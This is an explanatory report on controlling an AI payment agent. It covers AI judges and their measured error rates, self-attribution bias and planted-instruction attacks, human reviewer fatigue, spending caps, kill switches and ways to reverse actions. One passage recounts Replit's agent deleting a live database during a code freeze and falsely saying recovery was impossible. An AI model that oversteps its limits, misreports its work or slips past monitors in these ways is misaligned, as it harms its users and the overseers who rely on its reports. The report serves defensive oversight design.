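**A fresh context** matters if the agent and the judge run on the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions, mainly in coding and tool use. The models rated an action either in the conversation where they had just taken it or in a new one, where the user presented the identical action. They tended to rate it as safer and more correct in the original conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that had followed an attacker's planted instructions. More time to reason did not reliably help.

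The bias was strongest when a model judged an action it had just taken itself, and weak or absent when the action was a ready-made example placed in its conversation. A company that tests self-review on a fixed set of sample payments could therefore get good results and still have a poor control. It is safer to start a new conversation for every review and to test the judge on payments the agent itself proposed.

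Researchers disagree about how much models generally favour their own output. Khullar and colleagues review earlier studies which found that models systematically did so.

But a model can prefer its own poor work because it is a poor judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this explanation on 37,448 pairs of answers, and only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the level found in a control comparison. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for the quality of the work and the strictness of each judge. But labelling identical work as the judge's own or someone else's changed the scores it received. Khullar and colleagues found almost no effect from stating authorship outright, so the evidence on labels is mixed.

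Before the answer is known, the company can leave the author's name off whatever the judge reviews. It can also make sure that when a clerk corrects one of the agent's payments, no copy of the agent's model decides which version was better.

**Different information** has the strongest evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, studied coding agents whose commands can do more than their text shows. The same cleanup command might delete temporary files when run in one folder and source code when run in another, depending on a file it calls. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it.

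Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A judge that read the whole conversation cut this to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the same judge was given a short report of what each command had changed in an isolated copy of the system, harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and false blocks fell to 1.0% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects cut harm to 3.9% but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the reduction in false blocks came from observing the effects.

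When a less capable judge model received the report as additional evidence, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Who receives the evidence also matters. Another system in the same test showed the agent its own changes after each command and left it to undo any damage, and 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

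The payment company can't reverse a transfer once it has sent the money to a bank. But before paying, it can calculate the effect on its own books and tell the judge that the payment would leave the supplier €1,500 overpaid, or that the account has never received money before.

**Checks against records** go further, because they needn't involve a language model. A forged invoice may fool two models, even from different families, but the delivery record will still be missing. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examines where such outside evidence is most useful, focusing on narrow splits in a panel of judges. It describes an earlier system that used a formal logic checker only when five models split three to two. Similarly, the payment company could phone the supplier whenever its two judges disagree. This would not catch payments on which both judges are wrong, so the company should also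 phone about a random sample of the payments both approve.

### How AI reviewers have performed

The best measurements come from coding agents, because software companies have run judges on them at scale. Anthropic tested the judge in Claude Code on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff, and the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the judge missed 5.7%.

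In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. The payment agent's judge would make the same mistake if it treated a manager's message, "please sort out the machine supplier", as approval of a €9,000 invoice.

Anthropic's judge works in two stages. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reconsiders only what the filter flagged. The second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. If both sets of rates held for the payment agent, the filter alone would stop about 170 good payments a day and miss 66 wrong ones a year. With the second stage, the judge would stop eight good payments a day and miss 170 wrong ones a year. At €1,500 each, the 104 extra misses would cost €156,000 a year before any recoveries,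 but avoiding 162 false alarms a day would save people more than five hours of daily checking. Either option is reasonable, but the company's leadership should choose between them deliberately.

An independent stress test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about which systems the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. The judge reviewed 160 of the resulting actions, missing 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's permission and blocking 31.9% of those that didn't. Across all 253 actions that changed something, the miss rate rose to 81.0%, because more than a third were edits to files within the project, which Claude Code allows without review. Anthropic's 17% comes from real use, so the two results are compatible, but they show how much a judge's error rates depend on how clear the instructions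 are and which actions it reviews.

By August 2026 Anthropic had improved the judge and compared it with people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the judge stopped 89%. Testers caught only six commands that the judge missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. A judge can also reach any catch rate by blocking enough commands, and the test didn't measure false alarms.

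Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the judge. After Anthropic made changes in response, the judge's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test from Trajectory Labs to measure how much a judge adds to the agent's own resistance. Planted instructions succeeded against one OpenAI model in Codex 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer. Attempts against Anthropic's newest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without the judge, and none of 720 succeeded with it. Because those models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test can't show how good the judge is.

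OpenAI's own figures for its reviewer are similar to Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In tests with planted instructions, it caught 99.3% of the attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. That figure dropped to 90.2% when the researchers included deletions and tampering, though they considered many of the missed cases not serious enough to block.

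| Reviewer | Test | Wrong actions missed | Acceptable actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's judge (Anthropic) | 52 real oversteps; 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's judge (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 160 actions on unclear requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code's judge, improved (Anthropic) | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Codex's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Artificial oversteps; real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
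| Judge with the conversation only (Wu and colleagues) | 102 dangerous tasks; 102 safe twins | 17.6% of tasks ended in harm | 61.8% |
| Same judge with observed effects (Wu and colleagues) | 102 dangerous tasks; 102 safe twins | 7.8% of tasks ended in harm | 1.0% |

*StepGuard* (2026) sorts the 575 errors made by a model that checks agents' actions. Of these, 307 were false alarms, including 134 over harmless uses of tools that looked sensitive. A model that judges payments might likewise flag every change of bank details because such changes are often fraudulent, even when the supplier has confirmed the change by phone. Giving the model the record of the call would address this kind of false alarm.

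A strict guard can also make tasks fail, not just delay them. The guard in *TACT-Bench* that allowed most tasks to recover blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, while a stricter one blocked 32.2%. In 101 harmless tasks, the stricter guard never approved a call that the user had authorised, and 100 of those tasks failed.

For this reason, some developers accept a lower catch rate. OpenAI did so with an automated critic that reviews its engineers' code, reasoning that people stop using a safeguard that is slow or raises too many false alarms. Giving the critic access to the whole codebase and the ability to run the code improved both its catch rate and the share of its comments that were right. The payment company has less reason to accept a lower catch rate, because it may never recover a bad payment and most of its invoices can wait a day, whereas engineers who ignore a critic's comment can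 still fix the code later.

### Is AI review worth having?

The clearest advantages of a model judge are speed and scale. Wu and colleagues built one that took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. The example agent makes a payment about every 14 seconds, so a judge that fast could read every invoice along with its order.

Consistency is a more mixed benefit. In Anthropic's study, the testers' catch rate fell as sessions grew longer, but the judge's did not. However, a judge that accepts a certain kind of forged invoice may accept it every time, at up to 250 payments an hour, while a tired clerk who misses one may notice the next. A daily spending cap limits that loss in a way a second similar judge would not.

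Shared blind spots are therefore the most serious objection, and the best way to address them is to get better evidence rather than add more models. The company can make it harder for the agent to persuade the judge by withholding the agent's explanation, though the invoice can still mislead the judge. If an agent or outsider deliberately tries to deceive the judge, the judge's catch rate could fall below any rate measured on honest mistakes.

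An AI judge also can't be accountable for its decisions. Its stated reason may not be the real one, and it faces no consequences when a supplier goes unpaid. The company can make a named manager responsible for the judge's criteria, its error rates and the decision to keep using it. That makes someone answerable for the control as a whole, but it doesn't mean anyone has considered a particular payment. If a policy or law requires a person to consider the payment, the judge's accuracy doesn't determine whether it may take that person's place.

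These objections are reasons to design the judge carefully for the 1,920 small payments a day, which would realistically get no individual review without it. The objections matter more for the 80 payments above €10,000. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has the most favourable data and a product to sell.

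## Human approval that catches errors

A person at the company now has to approve two groups of payments each day, the 80 above €10,000 and the roughly 43 that the judge stops. On average the judge catches 3.2 of the four wrong payments a day, but if it escalates them to a clerk who approves everything, all four still go out.

### Four ways to divide the work

The FSB's June draft describes four ways for people and AI to share oversight. Each suits different actions by the payment agent.

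| Form of oversight | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every action before it takes effect | Payments above €10,000, payments to new or changed accounts, changes to bank details |
| AI-in-the-loop | Decide what to do about the cases that an AI system flags | Smaller payments, which the judge screens |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in from time to time, or when something looks wrong | Actions in the "act and notify" tier, such as putting an invoice on hold |
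| Human-in-command | Decide how much freedom the agent has and set its limits | Every tier |

The draft also lists a kill switch and a way for customers to contest a decision, both of which a company can add to any of the four.

The draft's example of a case where a person should approve every action is a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example of on-the-loop oversight is a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts a member of staff when a customer becomes frustrated. That works because staff can still help the customer after the alert. It would work badly for payments, because someone who checked a dashboard once an hour would find that 250 payments had already gone out.

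Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than approving individual decisions, according to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Their view is reasonable for the 1,920 smaller payments a day, because nobody is going to read them all. But making a finance director accountable for the agent does not stop a particular €200,000 transfer, so the largest payments need both accountability and individual approval.

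A company can also move actions from one form to another. The draft suggests setting triggers for this in advance. For example, if the evening comparison finds more than five wrong payments in a day, every payment above €2,000 could wait for approval until someone finds the cause.

### Ability, authority and incentive

The draft calls oversight meaningful, rather than a formality, if the people involved have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An assessor can ask the reviewers and their manager whether these three conditions are met.

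| Condition | Questions to ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can reviewers see the invoice, order and delivery record for themselves? Do they have time to read them? Would they recognise a forged invoice? | "The agent's summary is usually enough." |
| Authority | Can a reviewer refuse a payment without asking a manager? Can they pause the agent? When did someone last refuse a payment that a senior colleague wanted? | "They can raise it with the project team." |
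| Incentive | How does the company judge a reviewer's work? Who gets the blame for a late payment, and who for a wrong one? | "They have to clear the queue by five." |

Incentive is the easiest of these to overlook. A supplier whose payment is wrongly refused will probably complain within days, but a wrongly approved payment may go unnoticed for months, and by then nobody may remember who approved it. The draft suggests performance measures that reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. It also assigns monitoring of an AI system to staff who did not design or develop it, so the manager who championed the payment agent should not review its payments.

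### How well people review in practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does on its own, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they are needed most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested people on a simulated flight task, with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer showed two forms of automation bias. They missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its advice even when other, reliable instruments contradicted it.

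Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention. It explains part of the poor result in Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. Shorter shifts alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, because about five in six of those who saw the command early still missed it.

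What people are asked to judge may matter more. Claude Code users reject 3% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step, but 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so these rates don't measure errors caught. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand than with a line of code.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% where the judge reviewed actions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

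The testers in that study were reviewing code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

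Participants in one group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. They each took about 142 seconds, or eight seconds per decision. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision but did no better, approving 46% of the unrequested actions.

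Not all of those approvals were mistakes. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and arguably helpful, while only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants also had no real money at stake, but the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue can't explain much of the result. People seem to approve actions that look useful without asking whether anyone requested them, and the same habit would make them more likely to approve an invoice for plausible goods that nobody ordered.

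A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring most decisions, and later approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan treats the comparison with this group as exploratory, and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an assessor learns little by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

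None of these experiments tested an accounts clerk who has four minutes to compare an invoice with an order. The payment company's reviewers could do much better, but the company cannot assume they will. If they stop 60% of the wrong payments that the judge escalates, about 520 wrong payments a year will go out, instead of the 200 that the judge's catch rate alone would suggest. If they do only as well as Anthropic's testers, about 890 will go out, and the judge will make very little difference.

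### How many reviews a person can do

Each day, 80 payments need approval because they are above €10,000. The judge also raises about 43 alarms a day, of which about two concern these same payments, so there are 80 + 43 − 2 = 121 reviews a day. A routine check takes two minutes, but these are the largest and most doubtful payments, and some require a look at the contract or a phone call. At an average of four minutes each, the reviews take 484 minutes a day, or just over eight hours.

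This is a full day's work for one person with no breaks, and it doesn't count the few requests a day that involve new accounts or changed bank details. Someone who can review for six hours a day has only three minutes for each request. The company needs a second reviewer for part of the day.

Suppose the business grows, but the company still has one reviewer who works eight hours.

| Payments a day | Reviews a day | Minutes available per review | Hours needed at four minutes each |
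|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 121 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 4,000 | 242 | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| 8,000 | 484 | 1.0 | 32.3 |

Human approval can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, even while the policy still requires a person to approve every large payment and the log still shows a name beside each one. If the volume of requests doubles and the reviewer still spends four minutes on each, half of them will be left over at the end of each day, and the pressure to clear them will grow.

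A stricter judge can have the same effect even if payments don't grow. At the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's quick filter, for example, the total would rise to nearly 250 reviews a day. Whoever adjusts the judge also sets the reviewers' workload, so they should have to agree the change with the reviewers.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum number of approvals an hour that can be sustained. When requests exceed it, the company can add reviewers or pause low-priority agents. At four minutes per approval, the payment company's limit would be 15 an hour for each reviewer. Beyond that, the agent could hold back invoices that are not due for another week.

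The company can also remove requests that don't need a fresh decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows a reviewer to approve a specific pattern once, so that later actions matching it go ahead. For example, if the company pays its landlord €12,000 in rent every month, a standing approval could cover one payment of that amount to that account each month, and expire after six months unless someone renews it. If 20 of the 80 large payments a day were this predictable, the reviewer would save 80 minutes a day.

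Standing approvals are dangerous if they are broad. "Always allow payments to this supplier" would cover a forged invoice as well as a real one, and AWS advises against any that put no limits on the details. Tired reviewers will be tempted to grant them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off its requests for approval or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

### What the reviewer should see

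In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action was permitted, whether it matched their intention, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An approval screen can address the last three. For a payment to a supplier of machine parts, it might contain the following.

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
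|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay €14,200 today to the account ending 4417, for invoice 2291 |
| Reason for the request | The amount is above €10,000, and the supplier's account changed 12 days ago |
| Consequences | This would settle the invoice. The company has never paid this account before |
| Independent evidence | An order for €14,200 and a signed delivery record. No record of a phone call to confirm the new account |
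| What can be undone | Nothing once the money has left, unless the bank or recipient returns it |
| Cost of waiting | None for nine days, when the invoice falls due |
| Choices | Approve, refuse or ask for more information, with a reason |
| If nobody answers | After four hours, the request goes to a second reviewer. If that person does not answer either, the payment does not go out |

The most useful line here is the one about the missing phone call. The invoice, the order and the delivery record all agree, so a reviewer who saw only those would probably approve the payment. The company's software should fetch this evidence rather than the agent, because a mistaken agent may leave out the fact that would expose its mistake.

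AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, and regards approval as a formality if the request shows only the proposed action. The reasoning can help a reviewer trace an error, but it can also mislead them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The company can put the evidence first and the agent's explanation behind a button. It should also hide the judge's approval of a payment, since a reviewer who sees it has less reason to look further.

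Making approval take more than a click can be useful when the extra work forces the reviewer to check the request. For example, before approving a payment to a changed account, the reviewer could have to phone the supplier and type in the account number the supplier gives. The software would then compare it with the number in the agent's request.

The default for unanswered requests matters because reviewers take holidays and fall ill. If a request went ahead after the time limit, an overworked reviewer could approve a payment by failing to respond. AWS recommends a fallback that typically blocks the action, and a route to a second reviewer. Without that route, unanswered requests would delay payments, and someone would soon propose changing the default.

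### Telling careful review from rubber-stamping

Three signs suggest that approval has become a formality: reviewers approve nearly everything, decide within seconds, and record no reasons. Each can have an innocent explanation, and a high approval rate is the easiest to misread.

Of the 121 requests a day, only about 3.2 concern wrong payments, so a reviewer who investigated every request and never made a mistake would approve 97% of them. Claude Code's users also approve 97% of its requests, and Anthropic accepts that most of those requests are probably for safe commands. You can't tell from the approval rate whether a reviewer makes no mistakes or refuses four requests a day at random.

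The company learns more by splitting the figure according to why each payment needs approval. Where the judge has passed a payment and only its size triggers review, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99.9%. Where the judge has stopped the payment, a perfect reviewer would approve only about 93%. A reviewer who approves nearly all of both is probably releasing wrong payments that the judge had caught. The FSB draft also advises firms to investigate the opposite pattern, frequent overrides of an agent. These may mean that the agent is poor or that the reviewer has misunderstood the policy.

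Timing is better evidence. The log should record when each request arrived, when the reviewer opened it, which documents they looked at and when they decided. Someone who approves a €40,000 payment in eight seconds without opening the invoice has not reviewed it, even if the payment was correct. Long review times prove less, because a reviewer can leave the screen open while doing something else. A written reason helps if it refers to something the reviewer checked, such as "phoned supplier, confirmed account", but an automatically filled "OK" adds no evidence.

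The most direct test is to plant wrong payments among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. Both *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommend this. The component that sends payments needs a list of the planted ones so that it never sends them, and the reviewers must not be able to see that list.

What the company learns from planted payments depends on where it adds them. Adding them directly to the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers, while adding them before the judge tests the whole chain, which is what *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes. If the judge catches 80% of wrong payments and reviewers stop 60% of those, the chain stops only 48%. A company that tested each part alone could report two respectable figures and not notice that more than half of wrong payments get through.

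Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. Reviewers now see about three wrong payments among 121 requests a day, and on some days they may see none. If they know that some requests are tests and that the company counts how many they find, they have a reason to look closely. The company can also use these counts to reward good reviewing, regardless of how many real errors turn up.

Rotating reviewers helps with fatigue. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each request reaches 50 requests after three hours and 20 minutes, and could hand over to a colleague before then. The figure of 50 comes from people approving computer commands, which takes much less time per request, so the company should find its own limit by comparing how many planted payments reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

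Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to catch errors. DIGIT notes that the final FSB report lists workforce deskilling among the dangers of AI. A clerk who hasn't processed an invoice in two years may no longer notice that a supplier's prices look wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving a proportion of decisions to people. The payment company could have its reviewers handle 20 invoices a day from start to finish without the agent, which would take perhaps an hour or two of their time.

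The most popular remedy is to cut the number of requests. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests instead of 18 spent longer on each one but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. The extra time helps only if reviewers have independent evidence to examine and a reason to examine it. If they keep missing planted payments under those conditions, the company should stop counting their approval as protection against such payments and reduce the amount the agent can send.

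## Limiting, stopping and reversing actions

A limit on what the agent can send, a quick way to stop it, and a way to get the money back can each reduce what a run of wrong payments costs the company, even after the gate, the judge and the reviewers have all missed an error. These controls don't make a wrong payment less likely.

### How much can go wrong before the agent stops

The company can estimate its exposure to such a run with one multiplication:

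exposure = actions per hour × hours to stop × loss per action

The example agent makes 240 payments an hour that need no approval, at an average of €1,500 each. Suppose a fault sends all of them to the wrong accounts and the company takes 20 minutes to stop the agent. In that time 80 payments go out, so the exposure is 80 × €1,500 = €120,000, and each extra minute adds €6,000.

| How the company stops the fault | Time to stop | Payments sent | Exposure |
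|---|---|---|---|
| Software stops the agent automatically | 2 minutes | 8 | €12,000 |
| A person responds to an alert | 20 minutes | 80 | €120,000 |
| A person notices on an hourly check | Up to 60 minutes | 240 | €360,000 |
| The evening comparison finds it | Up to 8 hours | 1,920 | €2.88 million |

These figures assume that the company recovers none of the money and that the faulty agent makes payments of the usual size at the usual rate, which it may not. An agent stuck in a loop could work ten times as fast and send €1.2 million in 20 minutes. If a fault instead raised every payment to just under the €10,000 approval threshold, 80 payments would cost nearly €800,000. The company therefore needs limits on the rate and value of payments, as well as a fast way to stop the agent.

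### Permissions that expire

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. The FSB draft applies least privilege, the rule of granting only the permissions that are needed, to agents and any sub-agents. It also suggests access that changes with circumstances, so that a system can withdraw a permission as soon as the agent's behaviour looks unusual.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, describes eight practices for governing agents: tracing each action to an agent, containing the agent's environment, granting least privilege, checking actions at the moment they are taken, setting boundaries for escalation, testing continually, providing circuit breakers with human override, and naming an accountable person. On permissions, the bank wants systems to check which action is allowed, in what circumstances and on whose authority, as well as who is logging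 in. A payment agent, for example, might be allowed to pay invoices during working hours on the finance team's instruction, but not at midnight on another agent's instruction. The bank is still building this framework and calls many such practices "nascent", so the response is better evidence of what a large bank considers necessary than of what works.

Short-lived credentials, the keys or tokens that let software into another system, add a time limit. If the component that makes payments holds a bank credential that lasts ten minutes, its access lapses even when someone forgets to revoke it, and the exposure is at most €60,000 at the normal rate. This works only if the service that issues credentials refuses a new one once staff have stopped the agent, because automatic renewal would extend access beyond the ten minutes.

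### Why a generous cap may never take effect

The company might limit the agent to 300 small payments an hour and €450,000 an hour, both 25% above normal. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, recommends enforcing such limits at the gateway between the agent and its tools rather than in the prompt.

The period a cap covers matters as much as the amount. A malfunctioning agent could spend an hourly allowance of €450,000 within minutes, before anyone stopped it. A cap of €150,000 in any 20 minutes would limit it to €150,000 in that time. Several agents also need a shared cap, since four agents with separate limits of €150,000 could send €600,000 between them.

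Neither cap would stop the fault that sends every payment to the wrong account. The agent would still make 240 payments an hour, worth €360,000 in total, which is well below both limits, and it could continue until evening. A cap set above normal payment levels limits only errors that increase the number or size of payments.

A cap on *unconfirmed* payments would limit this error too. Every ten minutes, software could confirm payments by comparing the accounts in the bank's report of completed payments with a separate copy of the supplier list. The agent normally sends €60,000 in that time, so the company could cap unconfirmed payments at €90,000. If the accounts don't match, or the comparison stops running, the unconfirmed total rises to €90,000 and payments stop. The method fails if the separate list contains the same wrong account numbers, so the agent must not be able to update both lists.

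### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that halts the agent when a metric crosses a set threshold. It works best when the expected fault would change that metric.

| Measure | Normal level | Halt the agent at | Fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments an hour | 240 | 300 | A loop |
| Payments that banks return | About one a day | Three in an hour | Wrong account numbers |
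| Payments the judge stops | About five an hour | 15 in an hour | A batch of forged invoices, or a change in the agent |
| Age of the gate's payment totals | Under a minute | Five minutes | A failed data feed |

A lower threshold catches faults sooner but halts good work more often. The judge stops an average of 5.4 payments an hour. If those alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, the count will reach ten by chance in about one hour in 20, or roughly twice a week, but will reach 15 only about once a year. If a company chose ten, its staff would soon restart the agent without checking why it had stopped.

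A breaker can also reduce the agent's freedom without halting it. Telukunta and colleagues borrow the error budget from the engineers who keep large websites running. If the target is 99.9% correct payments, the budget is 0.1% of the agent's 2,000 daily payments, or two wrong payments a day. The agent gets more freedom while it stays within budget, and more of its payments need approval as the budget runs down. With weak reviewers, about 520 of the example agent's wrong payments go through each year, which is slightly over budget.

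The error budget counts only errors that someone has found. If suppliers who receive duplicate payments don't report them, the agent could be given more freedom while exceeding its budget every day. Errors found by auditing samples are a better basis for tracking the budget than complaints.

### Stopping the agent and carrying on without it

The FSB draft's definition of a kill switch covers everything from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. The payment company could act in steps, by sending every payment for approval, pausing new payments, cancelling queued payments, and revoking access to the bank. Restarting payments should require more authority than stopping them. A clerk who suspects a fault should be able to pause payments without asking a manager, because an unnecessary ten-minute pause does almost no harm when invoices are due in days.

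Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop payments it has already queued. Suppose the paying component holds every payment for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. A company that cancels the queue within 20 minutes of a fault loses nothing. If staff stop only the agent at 20 minutes, the 80 wrong payments already in the queue still go out, costing €120,000. The hold also delays warnings from the bank, such as returned payments, so the company needs a check on the queue itself.

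An agent also needs to be able to fail safely without human intervention. JPMorgan Chase suggests assessing whether an agent can detect that a system it relies on has degraded, avoid compounding the problem with retries, and pause or hand the work to a person. For example, a bank may accept a payment but fail to send confirmation. An agent that tries again will pay twice, so it should first check the original payment's status with the bank.

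People then have to do the urgent part of the agent's work. If only 200 invoices are due that day, two people spending two minutes on each invoice can check them all in under three and a half hours. They need the bank's list of completed payments, because the agent's records may be wrong. They also need bank access and recent practice, which the company cannot arrange quickly during a fault.

### Three ways to reverse an action

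**Database transactions** group several changes so that all of them take effect or none does. If the agent is updating a supplier's name, address and tax number and the third change fails, the database discards the first two. This protection ends once the database commits the changes (makes them permanent). It also covers only the database, so the company can't use it to withdraw an instruction that has reached the bank.

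**Backups** let the company restore data after a commit. Some systems save snapshots at intervals. For example, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a guide to its platform for building software with an AI agent, describes checkpoints that include the code, the files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases. Neon, which has hosted databases for Replit, describes a way to inspect an old version before restoring it. Its system creates a branch of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, and the user can test that branch without touching live data.

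Restoring a full backup can cause a new error. If the payment company restores its ledger to a copy from two hours earlier, about 480 small payments worth €720,000 in total will be missing, and the invoices they covered will look unpaid. The gate relies on the ledger, so it could let the agent pay those invoices again. Before restarting the agent, staff have to add the missing payments from the bank's records.

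**Compensating transactions** are new actions that offset a completed one. If the agent overpays a supplier by €1,500, the company can deduct that amount from the next invoice. Each offset needs a reference to the original payment, so that two clerks don't both deduct the money. A refund to a customer is a payment and should go through the same gate as any other, or an attacker could steal money by asking the agent to correct an invented mistake.

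A compensating transaction repairs one particular action after the event, so it is not a compensating control, which stands in for a missing safeguard. For example, being able to deduct an overpayment from a supplier's next invoice doesn't replace a reviewer who would have prevented the overpayment, especially if the money went to a fraudster, because there will be no next invoice to deduct it from.

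Some actions have no real reversal:

- **Disclosing data.** The company can ask the recipient to delete a file, but can't be sure that no copy remains.
- **Paying a fraudster who has moved the money.** A recall request finds an empty account.
- **Deleting the only copy of a record.** The company can at best rebuild it from other sources.
- **Sending a message that people act on.** A correction doesn't undo a decision that someone made because of the original.
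- **Completing a trade.** The firm can make an opposite trade, but only at the new price.

For these actions, the company has to rely on prevention and limits. It can apply the exposure formula to data by counting records instead of euros. An agent that can read 6,000 supplier records an hour could disclose 2,000 of them in 20 minutes. With a limit of 300 an hour, it could disclose no more than 300 in that time, even if it used the whole allowance at once.

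### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the software business community he founded. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the live system.

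| Absent control | What happened | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | The agent ran destructive commands on live data | It separated the two automatically |
| A freeze that the platform enforced | The agent made changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters | It announced a mode for planning without changing code |
| Reliable information about recovery | The agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible | It improved restoration and gave the agent access to its documentation |

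Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had said that a rollback would not work. According to Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. Someone who trusted the agent might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing more about AI, he "would have challenged that". Companies should follow tested recovery procedures rather than rely on advice from the agent that caused the damage.

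Separating the databases was the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. The planning mode is weaker. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted it would enforce a true freeze, since a user still has to choose the mode.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds an app's live data, and reads it through a read-only copy. But the agent can change the structure of the development database, for instance by deleting a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. Preventing this kind of loss therefore still depends partly on human approval, with its usual weaknesses. An assessor would also have to separately check the agent's access to any outside database the user has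 connected.

### Records that let someone reconstruct an action

Replit's agent later said it had "panicked", but a model's stated reason may not be the real one. FINOS's *Response to Consultation* therefore asks the FSB to recommend records of decisions and actions instead of logs of a model's written reasoning. That reasoning can still give an investigator a lead, but the company should keep it separate from the facts.

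For a payment that went to the wrong account, a useful record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acted | Payment agent 3, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| On whose authority | A finance manager's instruction at 09:00 to pay Friday's invoices |
| What the agent read | Invoice 3307 and the supplier's record, as they stood at 10:42 |
| What it proposed | Pay €1,500 to the account ending 8820 |
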